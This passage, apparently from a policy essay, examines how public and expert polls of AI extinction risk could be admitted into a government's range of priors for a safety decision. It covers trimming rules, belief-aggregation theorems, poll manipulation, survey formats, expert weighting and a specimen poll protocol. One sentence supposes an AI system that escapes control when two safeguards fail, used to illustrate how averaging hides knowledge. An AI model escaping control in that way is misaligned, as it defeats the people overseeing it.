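With a range of 0.38 to 15 percent, the government rejects the measure at an alpha of 0.6, which gives 9.2 percent, and adopts it at 0.7, which gives 10.6 percent. The decision changes at an alpha of about 0.66. Most of the experimental subjects whose alphas clustered just above one half would therefore have rejected the measure, even with the public's 15 percent included.

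### Admitting every individual

The most inclusive rule lets in every answer. If the answers are *p*₁ to *p<sub>n</sub>*, the bounds are

$$\left[\min_i p_i,\ \max_i p_i\right]$$

Rethink Priorities estimated that 13 percent of the public would answer zero, which would set the lower bound at 0 percent. A single answer of 100 percent would set the upper bound at 100 percent. No evidence can change bounds at those two values.

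The tournament's forecasters produce almost the same result, so lay estimates aren't the cause. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. The highest forecast is equivalent to 3.19 percent a year, or about 92 percent by 2100. Grilo calls the zeros nonsensical and supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. Excluding the zeros barely narrows the range, because the lowest remaining forecast is about 1 in 100 billion.

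With an upper bound of 92 percent, a maxmin government would adopt the measure even if it cost nine times as much. The other 162 forecasters' estimates would no longer affect its decision.

### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed range drops a share *t* of the answers at each end:

$$\left[Q_t,\ Q_{1-t}\right]$$

where *Q<sub>t</sub>* is the answer that a share *t* of people fall below. With the zeros left out, Grilo's 5th and 95th percentiles correspond to about one in a million and 37 percent by 2100. The government would adopt the measure under maxmin and at any alpha above about 0.27, without having asked a single member of the public.

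Heavier trimming doesn't necessarily reverse this. A quarter of the tournament's experts gave 12 percent or more, so trimming the top quarter of their estimates still leaves an upper bound of 12 percent. The original rejection depended on reducing each group to its median. A government that cares about respectable minority opinion among experts could have adopted the measure from the start.

The public's median answer is 15 percent, so trimming less than half the answers from each end can't bring their upper bound below that. To remove the zeros, the government would have to cut more than 13 percent of the answers from the bottom. If it pooled everyone before trimming, the trimmed range would mostly describe the public, because the 163 forecasters would make up only 6 percent of a pool that included Rethink Priorities' 2,407 respondents.

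### Choosing the groups

The worked example began with a range of group medians. If *m<sub>g</sub>* is the median of group *g*, the bounds are

$$\left[\min_g m_g,\ \max_g m_g\right]$$

This rule ignores extreme individuals, but it gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who were picked because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe is a broader event than extinction, but a government that took its bounds from these two groups would have a much wider range than one that used the tournament's medians. The government with the wider range would adopt the measure.

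The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer horizon. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad AI outcome within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. These outcomes included extinction, and the loss of at least half of humanity together with a large drop in wellbeing. Both figures are far above 10 percent, so if the measure removed a tenth of that longer-run risk at the same price, it would be justified across the whole range even without lay estimates.

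Splitting a group can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, because the median of the whole lies between the medians of its parts. Suppose the public's median were 8 percent, with medians of 12 percent among women and 5 percent among men. Under maxmin, a government that treated the public as one group would reject the measure, while one that listed women and men separately would adopt it, even though people's opinions were the same in both cases.

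The experts' median also depends on recruitment. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and that 51 percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. A different set of experts might have given a median far from 3 percent. This is a reason to treat the starting range with caution, but it isn't evidence for the public's figure.

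### Averaging within each group

Instead of a median, the government could give each group a weighted average and take the range of those:

$$q_g = \sum_{i \in g} w_i\,p_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in g} w_i = 1, \qquad \text{bounds } \left[\min_g q_g,\ \max_g q_g\right]$$

The weights might correct for an unrepresentative sample or favour people with better track records. One respondent then has very little effect on the average. In an equally weighted sample of 2,407, a person who switches from 0 to 100 percent raises the average by 0.04 percentage points.

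Means are higher than medians, though, because the answers are skewed. In Grilo's analysis, the tournament's mean yearly risk, excluding zeros, corresponds to about 9 percent by 2100, and the median to 1 percent. A government that used the tournament's mean alone would just reject the measure. If it added the public's mean of 26 percent, it would adopt the measure even with 90 percent of the weight on the best case.

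Weighting the estimates by skill could lower the figures again. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. That skill is only a proxy for accuracy about extinction, which nobody can check.

### Discounting the public

A government that thinks lay estimates carry some information, but less than expert ones, could move the public's figure *L* part of the way towards the experts' figure *E*:

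$$q = \lambda L + (1-\lambda)E$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the public. With *L* at 15 percent and *E* at 3, the result exceeds 10 percent only if λ is above 0.58. Equal weights give 9 percent and the government rejects the measure. If *L* is the public's mean of 26 percent, a λ of just over 0.3 is enough for the government to adopt it.

The simplest discount divides the lay figure by a constant. Dividing 15 percent by 1.5 is enough to bring it down to the break-even point. Dividing by more than 5 puts it inside the existing range, where it has no effect. Dividing by more than about 39 makes it the new lower bound, even though the undiscounted figure lies above the existing range.

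There is no good way to choose how much to discount the public's estimates. The public's weaker record in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests doesn't show how far its extinction estimate is off, or in which direction. A poll would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 to justify raising an estimate from 3 to 10 percent, which is a lot to expect from people with little information about AI.

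The discount also has to allow for what people mean by their numbers. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the probability at around 15 percent, the same as the public's median. If an optimist uses 15 percent to express a low risk, a government that enters it as a literal prior has misread the answer before applying any discount.

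The table shows the probability on which the government would in effect act under several of these rules. The government adopts the measure whenever that probability is above 10 percent.

| What enters the set | Range | Maxmin | Alpha 0.6 | Alpha 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' and experts' medians | 0.38–3% | 3%, rejects | 2.0%, rejects | 2.2%, rejects |
| Those medians and the public's 15% | 0.38–15% | 15%, adopts | 9.2%, rejects | 10.6%, adopts |
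| Those medians and the graduates' 2% | 0.38–3% | 3%, rejects | 2.0%, rejects | 2.2%, rejects |
| Those medians and the graduates' 1 in 30 million | near 0–3% | 3%, rejects | 1.8%, rejects | 2.1%, rejects |
| Those medians and the public's 15%, averaged equally with the experts' 3% | 0.38–9% | 9%, rejects | 5.6%, rejects | 6.4%, rejects |
| Tournament forecasts, 5th to 95th percentile | near 0–37% | 37%, adopts | 22%, adopts | 26%, adopts |
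| Every tournament forecast | 0–92% | 92%, adopts | 55%, adopts | 64%, adopts |

### The average depends on the scale

Faced with two medians from the same graduates, a government might simply average them. The ordinary (arithmetic) average of 2 percent and 1 in 30 million is about 1 percent, because the tiny figure adds almost nothing. The geometric average, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is

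$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{30{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.000026$$

or about 0.0026 percent, which is 1 in 39,000. If the government averaged the numbers that the graduates wrote after "1 in", it would get about 1 in 15 million. These averages run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 15 million, and each uses the same two answers.

All of the averages are below 10 percent, so the choice between them doesn't affect the decision here. It can in other cases. For example, a government would adopt the measure if it used the arithmetic average of the experts' 3 percent and the public's mean of 26 percent, which is 14.5 percent, but would reject it if it used the geometric average, which is 8.8 percent.

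The arithmetic average makes sense if the government believes one of two figures is right but has no idea which, because its own probability is then halfway between them. The geometric average suits errors that multiply, where an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But it is very sensitive to the lowest figure, which in the graduates' case may have been determined by the questionnaire. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest events from its list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. If the low median had been 1 in 300,000, the geometric average would have been ten times as high, while the arithmetic average would still have been about 1 percent.

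There is also no comparable expert figure for the 1 in 30 million. The experts answered in percentages, and at the time of the interview the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the list of rare events on experts or superforecasters. If the experts' median had fallen by the same factor as the graduates', it would have been 1 in 20 million. A range from 1 in 30 million to 3 percent may therefore reflect the difference in question format more than the difference between the two groups. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity below its announcement, expected the list to lower tournament participants' answers less, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker than it was for graduates would still divide the answers by 600.

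### What theorems about combining beliefs permit

Most of economists' theorems about how a society should combine its members' beliefs start from the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, so should society. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a counterexample. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At 85 percent, each expects to gain 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both prefer the duel. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, and at least one of them must be badly wrong.

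The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity and argued that society has no duty to respect it. The same could happen with AI if two governments both favoured a race because each was sure of winning. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes can't. They would accept a unanimous preference only if there is a single belief that could justify it for each person if everyone held that belief.

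The 2004 paper limits the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The principle then holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of individual values and its probability is a weighted sum of individual probabilities:

$$P_{\text{society}} = \sum_i w_i\,P_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

This result supports arithmetic averaging over geometric averaging. It doesn't require a government to give weight to the public's estimates, since the theorem allows some weights to be zero and even allows one person to have all the weight. It also produces a single probability rather than bounds. Equal weights on 0.38, 3 and 15 percent would give 6.1 percent, and the government would reject the measure.

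Even agreement on probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses cases of "complementary ignorance", where people agree only because each lacks what the others know. Suppose an AI system escapes control if safeguards A and B both fail. One engineer knows that A has failed and gives B a 1 percent chance of failing. Another knows that B has failed and gives A a 1 percent chance. Both put the risk at 1 percent, so any average of their estimates is also 1 percent, although between them they know that the system will escape. Averaging a poll would similarly hide anything important about AI that only a few respondents had noticed.

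In other theorems, the decision-maker keeps a set of priors. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, consider a decision-maker consulting experts, all of whom follow maxmin and share the decision-maker's values. A natural version of the Pareto principle implies that the decision-maker's priors are weighted averages of the experts' priors, with weights drawn from a set of acceptable weightings. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* shows that this is the only rule that respects unanimity if the decision-maker's valuation of an option can depend only on the experts' valuations of that option.

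These two results concern experts, but a government could borrow the method and treat the public as one more adviser with a cap on its weight. If the cap is *w*, the upper bound is

$$15w + 3(1-w)$$

percent. A cap of one quarter gives 6 percent, and the government rejects the measure. With the public's mean in place of its median, the same cap gives 8.75 percent and a cap of one third gives 10.7. This is the discounting rule again, but with the discount stated openly as a limit on influence. The theorem leaves the size of the cap to the government.

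*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) takes the beliefs of society's members as its inputs. Society follows maxmin over a set of priors that may contain only weighted averages of its members' priors, so it can't be more uncertain than their disagreement warrants. The paper also covers a society whose set includes every member's belief. For extinction from AI, that society would again have bounds of 0 and 100 percent.

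*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) allows each person to have a set of priors, and counts a preference only if it holds under every prior in that person's set. Suppose an expert finds anything from 1 to 12 percent plausible and a citizen anything from 5 to 40. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) explains that a society that respects every unanimous preference, and gives weight to both people's tastes, must keep its set of priors within the overlap, here 5 to 12 percent. Including the citizen would then raise the lower bound from 1 to 5 percent and leave the upper bound at 12, the opposite of what happens with a range of medians. But if some citizens are certain the probability is 0 and others think it is at least 50 percent, there is no overlap, and society can respect unanimity only by ignoring somebody's tastes.

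Danan and colleagues therefore consider a weaker principle, which applies only when people's tastes don't conflict. Society's set may lie anywhere within the full span of individual beliefs, here 1 to 40 percent, but need not cover all of it. The government could use the expert's 1 to 12 percent and drop the citizen's range entirely.

Kurata and Nakamura think this leaves society too free to discard beliefs. In the example, neither person is confident that the measure is worthwhile, because both find some probability below 10 percent plausible. A government that used only the citizen's 40 percent would be confident anyway. Kurata and Nakamura propose that if nobody judges an option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either, again only where tastes don't conflict. Society's set must then contain some average of the priors for every way of picking one from each person. Picking each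 person's lowest prior requires a prior between 1 and 5 percent, and picking each person's highest requires one between 12 and 40, so the government's bounds must reach down to 5 percent or lower and up to 12 or higher. The expert's range satisfies this if the averages may put all the weight on one person.

These theorems assume that beliefs are coherent but don't address whether they are accurate. In the 2004 model, each person has a complete and consistent probability for every event. A graduate who says 2 percent and later 1 in 30 million has no such single probability for a government to average. Sets of priors fit this person better, since the two answers could be the ends of one range. But they don't fit people who rate extinction from nuclear war as more likely than extinction from all causes combined.

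According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a planner who suspects citizens' beliefs are biased should prefer a policy only if it is better under every belief in the full span of individual beliefs. For the safety measure, this test would be inconclusive once the public's 15 percent was added to the tournament's medians, because the measure is worthwhile at 15 percent and wasteful at 3. Without the public's estimate, the test clearly rejects the measure. The test protects against bias only when people err in different directions, because if everyone overestimated the risk, the true probability would lie outside the span.

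### A poll can raise the upper bound but can't lower it

Under maxmin, only the upper bound matters for this measure. If the current upper bound is *u* and the government admits a new figure *x*, the upper bound becomes the larger of the two:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \max(u, x)$$

Once a frightening poll has raised the upper bound, no number of reassuring polls can bring it down. Alpha-maxmin does little to change this. With an alpha of 0.6, reducing the lower bound from 0.38 percent to zero reduces the blended probability by only 0.15 percentage points.

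This fits badly with the aim of giving the public a voice. Citizens who think AI is safe would have no influence on the decision, however many they were. The public as a whole would have influence only on questions where it was more worried than the experts, and it isn't always. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public's median was 35 percent, against 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. Under maxmin, admitting the public's figure for that event would not change the decision.

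The rule would also reward people who commission polls. A campaigner who wants the measure needs just one admissible figure above 10 percent. If each new poll has a probability *s* of producing one, through its sample, wording or answer format, the probability that at least one of *n* polls does is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With *s* at 20 percent, the chance that at least one poll succeeds is 67 percent with five polls and 89 percent with ten, even if public opinion never changes. At the rate Rethink Priorities paid in 2023, a poll of 1,000 people costs about $760 in rewards, which is very little to spend on influencing a national policy.

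Someone who wanted to raise the upper bound could do it faster by choosing the audience than by repeating the poll. After the talk, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median estimate of 70 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment. A rule loose enough to admit any published group median would raise the upper bound to 70 percent, and the government would then pay up to 7 percent of everything at stake for a measure that removed a tenth of the risk. There is no sign that anyone has commissioned a poll to move an official bound, but people would have an incentive to do so once a government announced that polls could move its bounds.

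AI companies would have little reason to respond with their own polls, since low figures don't count. They would do better to challenge the admission rule, for example by asking the government to average all polls before taking the range. Low polls would then matter as much as high ones, and both sides would have a reason to pay for polls. With the public's 15 percent and the graduates' 2 percent, the average is 8.5 percent and the government rejects the measure. A third poll at 30 percent would raise the average to 15.7 percent, and the companies would need two more polls near zero to bring it back below 10 percent.

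Respondents could also misstate their estimates if they knew how the government would use them. Under the most inclusive rule, anyone who wanted the measure could secure it by answering 100 percent. A mean gives everyone a small reason to exaggerate. A median is harder to manipulate, because someone who sincerely answers 40 percent can't raise a median of 15 percent by answering 100. But someone who believes 5 percent and dislikes AI companies could help raise it by answering 50. If few answers lie near the median, as in surveys where it jumped from almost nothing to 1 percent, a small number of such people could change the bound substantially.

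## Can a better-designed survey produce figures fit for use?

Most of the faults in AI polls also appear in surveys about health, savings and politics, and researchers in those fields have tested remedies for many of them. Several remedies help with ordinary risks, but it is harder to tell whether they help with extinction, because nobody can check the answers.

### Small probabilities

An ordinary percentage scale has hardly any room below 1 percent. A magnifier scale also runs from 0 to 100 percent, but it enlarges the part below 1 percent into a logarithmic line, with 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally spaced. In an early test, 207 people estimated the chances of six events on several scales. Their median estimate for having sextuplets was 1 in 100 on a plain line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. Their estimates for common events, such as catching a cold, didn't change.

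The same people also gave their answers as "1 in X", the format behind the graduates' median of 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. That format did worst on every measure, with answers that agreed least with people's own rankings of the six events, changed most when people answered again two weeks later, and were most often missing or wrong. This is a reason to distrust the 1 in 30 million, though it doesn't make the graduates' earlier 2 percent right. Even on the magnifier, the correlation between first and second answers was only 0.55.

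Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned people in a representative Dutch sample to answer by typing a percentage, using a plain line or using a line with a magnifier. Both lines produced fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 percent than typing did, especially among people who are weak with numbers. Fewer answers of 0 and 100 would help anyone setting bounds, since a single one can fix a bound permanently.

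Magnifiers on risk scales can also mislead. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from a European project on medicine safety, warns that readers may think a cut from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is as large as one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, though the first removes 9 percentage points and the second 0.9. A magnifier can also make rare events seem less likely, so it may replace an upward bias with a downward one.

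*The Improbability Scale* proposes using logarithms throughout. If *p* is the probability of an event, its score is

$$IS = -\log_{10}(p)$$

Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8 and drawing a royal flush scores 5.8. The public's median of 15 percent for extinction from AI also scores 0.8, and the graduates' two medians score 1.7 and 7.5. The scale makes the gap between the graduates' medians easy to see, but a higher score means a smaller risk, which is also what makes "1 in X" confusing.

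Pollsters can also give people the known rates of other hazards for comparison. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this on the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, according to Rodriguez and Harris. Rodriguez first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. When Karger mentioned that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

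One successful survey is weak evidence, and controlled tests are less encouraging. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) ran three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of various hazards with or without comparison risks. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events but did not narrow the large gap between estimates given as "1 in x" and those given as "x in 100,000". If people judge extinction risk as they judge these hazards, both the examples and the unit helped to lower the graduates' median, and adding examples to a survey will not stop the choice of unit from affecting its figures.

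A pollster could avoid units by asking only whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a familiar event. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes this as an option for the Forecasting Research Institute. If each comparison halves the remaining range, three comparisons narrow a range of eight orders of magnitude to one. Morris also points out that people tend to ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them, and no question format removes this difficulty.

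The introduction to a survey can also affect the answers. In *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024), an experiment with 800 people, instructions that highlighted electromagnetic fields made participants rate those fields as riskier. Highlighting carbon monoxide, a more familiar hazard, had no comparable effect. Extinction from AI is unfamiliar to most people, so the invitation and opening questions shouldn't mention it.

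Since no format is known to be right, a pollster should assign respondents to formats at random and publish the gap between the results. A large gap would show that the figure depends heavily on the format, though a small one wouldn't prove that the answers are accurate.

### People who have no number in mind

The simplest remedy for people who have never thought about the subject is a visible "don't know" button, but then the pollster has to decide what to do with those who press it. The economist Charles Manski's approach to missing data is to ask how far their answers could move the result. If a share *d* give no answer and the others average *m*, the average for the whole sample must satisfy

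$$(1-d)\,m \;\le\; \text{average} \;\le\; (1-d)\,m + d$$

Suppose 18 percent of respondents press the "not sure" button, the same share who were "not sure" in YouGov's April 2026 poll, and the rest give an average probability of 26 percent. The average for all respondents could then be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent, because the missing answers could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Leaving out the unsure respondents assumes that their average would have matched everyone else's.

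Other respondents give a rounded number rather than exactly what they believe. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari studied answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, and found that they clustered at multiples of 5 and 10 percent. About half of respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle. People can therefore be more precise about small probabilities than the clustering suggests, but a step from 1 to 2 percent is still very coarse for measuring extinction risk.

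The three economists later wrote follow-up questions for the same survey. Interviewers asked 1,293 older people how likely they were to develop dementia, then whether the answer was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give a range. Nearly half had no precise probability in mind. The median width of their ranges was 20 percentage points, and about 30 percent of the ranges did not contain the person's own first answer. People who had a precise but very small probability in mind tended to overstate it at first.

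A pollster could use the same questions for extinction. Someone who answers 50 percent would say whether they meant "equally likely either way" or "no idea", and someone who answers 15 percent could give a range of 0 to 30 percent. Ranges suit bounds better than single numbers because they show which respondents have priors of their own. Asking for ranges may also make people less suggestible. In an experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that an arbitrary number influenced answers less when people described a whole distribution than when they gave one figure.

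### Weighting people by what they know

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance, which he called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value. They choose these so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 percent of the time, between the middle and high values 45 percent of the time, and above the high value 5 percent of the time.

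If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of true answers that actually fell in interval *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share that should have, and *N* is the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

$$2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\!\left(\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

A chi-square test converts the mismatch into an accuracy score, roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Each expert's weight is the accuracy score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

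The example shows three invented people who answered ten seed questions and also gave a probability of extinction from AI.

| Person | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 2% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Cara | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 40% |

Cara's ranges were so narrow that eight of the ten true answers fell outside them. The group's estimate is 17 percent with equal weights and 3.2 percent with performance weights. If a safety measure is worthwhile only above 10 percent, the government would adopt it using equal weights but reject it using performance weights. The method does not favour low estimates. If Ana had said 40 percent and Cara 2 percent, the performance-weighted estimate would have been 35 percent.

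Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines accuracy and information, but did worse on accuracy alone. In 25 of the 33 studies, at least one expert had acceptable accuracy.

Those experts sat through interviews that often last hours, which a pollster can't ask of respondents. A pollster would have to use simpler questions and rougher weights, perhaps just keeping the better-scoring half. There is some support for this in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, where Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and report that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. But people who do well on seed questions may not be good at forecasting extinction.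 Knowing how often lightning kills shows a useful grasp of small probabilities, but not an understanding of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, accuracy on other questions was only weakly related to forecasts about AI.

Weighting also gives some respondents more influence than others, so it suits a poll meant as evidence better than one meant to give people like Cara a voice.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check

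Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, which can't work for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose adding a reward for predicting other forecasters' judgements. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, two teams work separately and each member earns more the closer they come to the other team's median. If both teams are careful and have similar information, a forecaster's best guess about the other team's conclusion is their own best guess about the truth. In an earlier experiment by Karger and colleagues, on questions whose answers became known, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by direct payment for accuracy.

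Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs if they think they know better than the other team. A respondent who believes the risk is 15 percent but expects the other team to say 3 percent earns more by saying 3. If a public poll used experts as the other team, it would collect the public's guesses about expert opinion, which a government can get from the experts. Reciprocal scoring also can't create foresight. *Improving judgments of existential risk* answers the objection that long-range accuracy falls quickly to chance by saying that forecasting tournaments of this kind are more likely to reward good short-range updating than long-range vision.

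Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, lets people disagree with the majority. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{points for answer } k = \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{actual share giving } k}{\text{predicted share giving } k}\right)$$

The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose a poll asks whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1 percent. People predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. A "yes" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points, and a "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

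The scoring rewards honesty because people's own views affect what they expect of others. Someone who worries about AI takes their own worry as a sign that others worry too. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the rest of the public predicts, which makes "yes" their best answer. Prelec proved that if everyone reasons this way and the sample is large, answering truthfully is each person's best response when everyone else does the same.

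Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists in 2012, with donations to charity as the reward. Of those given the incentive, 1.7 percent admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. This suggests that the method encourages honesty, but the main problem with a poll on extinction is that respondents lack knowledge, and the serum rewards an honest guess as much as an honest judgement. A surprisingly common answer also need not be well informed, since a fringe belief would score well if most people didn't realise how many others held it.

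### Giving people time and information

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers both times without deliberating. If the two groups' answers change by different amounts, the difference is the effect of the event, unless chance or dropouts explain it.

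Organisers have held several deliberative polls on AI, mostly about how to use or regulate it. One by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues covered AI in public decisions, such as where to settle refugees. The Stanford centre CDDRL, which houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on its *Science and Technology* page that participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions after learning about the specific cases.

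In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67. With samples of that size, chance alone could make the participants' and control group's final answers to a yes-or-no question differ by up to about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussions would narrow those margins.

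Citizens' assemblies also write recommendations. In 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen citizens for several weekends to advise on AI policy. None of these events appears to have asked for a probability of extinction. The closest evidence is mixed. The audience's mean estimate rose by 6 points at the Harvard talk by a prominent pessimist, while experts who spent four months arguing with superforecasters halved theirs. Estimates may depend more on whom people hear from than on how long they spend on the question.

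The main objection to deliberation as a source of numbers is that whoever writes the briefing, picks the experts and frames the questions can steer the result without lying. Sponsors add to this worry when they sell or use the technology under discussion. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that Stanford's lab ran a multinational forum on AI chatbots with Meta, and Stanford CDDRL announced that DoorDash and Microsoft had joined a forum on AI agents. Organisers of deliberative polls usually have advisers from opposing sides vet the briefing, but on AI extinction the advisers would first have to agree on whether an expert who puts the risk at 50 percent and one who puts it near zero deserve equal time.

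Some evidence suggests that participants do weigh reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support voiced in discussion predicted how a group's opinion would shift, and did so better when speakers justified their views well. It did not predict the shift better when speakers offered new arguments. But participants can only weigh the arguments they hear, and even well-justified arguments can be one-sided.

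Longer discussion may not help either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 22 people in the institute's adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and mostly understood one another's arguments by the end, yet their views barely converged. A cheaper alternative is to have people talk to an AI model. When 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six leading models in an experiment, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls. But for a question about whether AI will kill everyone, the model's maker would be even less suitable as a moderator than Meta.

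An organiser can measure how much a briefing sways respondents by commissioning two honest briefings, one from a worried researcher and one from a sceptic, and randomly assigning each respondent to read one. If the two groups then give very different estimates, the estimates depend largely on which briefing people read.

### A specimen protocol

Suppose a government wants a poll on extinction from AI that could enter its set of priors. The pollster recruits 4,000 adults from randomly drawn addresses for "a survey about future events". The central question is:

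> How likely is it that artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human being by 31 December 2100? Include deaths caused by people using AI as well as by AI acting on its own. If you have no view, choose "don't know".

Half the sample types a percentage, with decimals allowed. The other half uses a logarithmic scale, first choosing a band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", and then a number within it.

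Respondents first answer six seed questions in their assigned format. Three concern fairly common events: rolling a seven with two dice (1 in 6), a newborn being a twin (about 3 in 100) and a stranger having a birthday tomorrow (1 in 365). Three concern rare ones: dying from a bee or wasp sting (about 1 in 50,000), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and drawing a royal flush in five cards (1 in 650,000). Respondents earn a small bonus for accuracy on these questions but nothing for their answer on extinction. A random half of each format group sees the correct answers before the extinction question, creating four groups of about 1,000.

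After giving a probability, respondents state the range they find plausible, and those who said 50 percent explain what they meant. They then estimate the chance of extinction from any cause and write down their main reason for worrying or not worrying about AI. Three months later, the pollster interviews them again, half in the same format as before and half in a different one.

Before the first interview, the government publishes its admission rule. The figure it will admit is the median among the half of respondents who did best on the seed questions, across all four groups. It will count only polls registered in advance, and each new poll will replace the previous one, so that nobody can raise the upper bound by polling until a high number turns up. Any of these results excludes the poll from the bounds:

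| Check | Result that excludes the poll |
|---|---|
| Format and examples | The medians of any two of the four groups differ by more than a factor of 3 |
| Small probabilities | Among the better-scoring half, the median answer to any rare seed question is wrong by more than a factor of 10 |
| Consistency | More than a fifth of respondents rate extinction from AI as likelier than extinction from any cause |
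| Missing opinions | More than a quarter answer "don't know" or say that their 50 percent meant "no idea" |
| Stability | Among people who kept their format, the rank correlation between interviews is below 0.5, or the median changes by more than a factor of 3 |
| New information | Specialists who read the reasons, without the probabilities, find nothing that the experts' estimates left out |

The factor of 3 comes from the decision about the safety measure, where the break-even point of 10 percent is about three times the experts' figure of 3 percent. If changing the scale moves a poll's result by more than that, the poll can't show whether the public is above or below the break-even point. The other thresholds are judgement calls, and a legislature could reasonably choose different ones, provided it did so before seeing the data.

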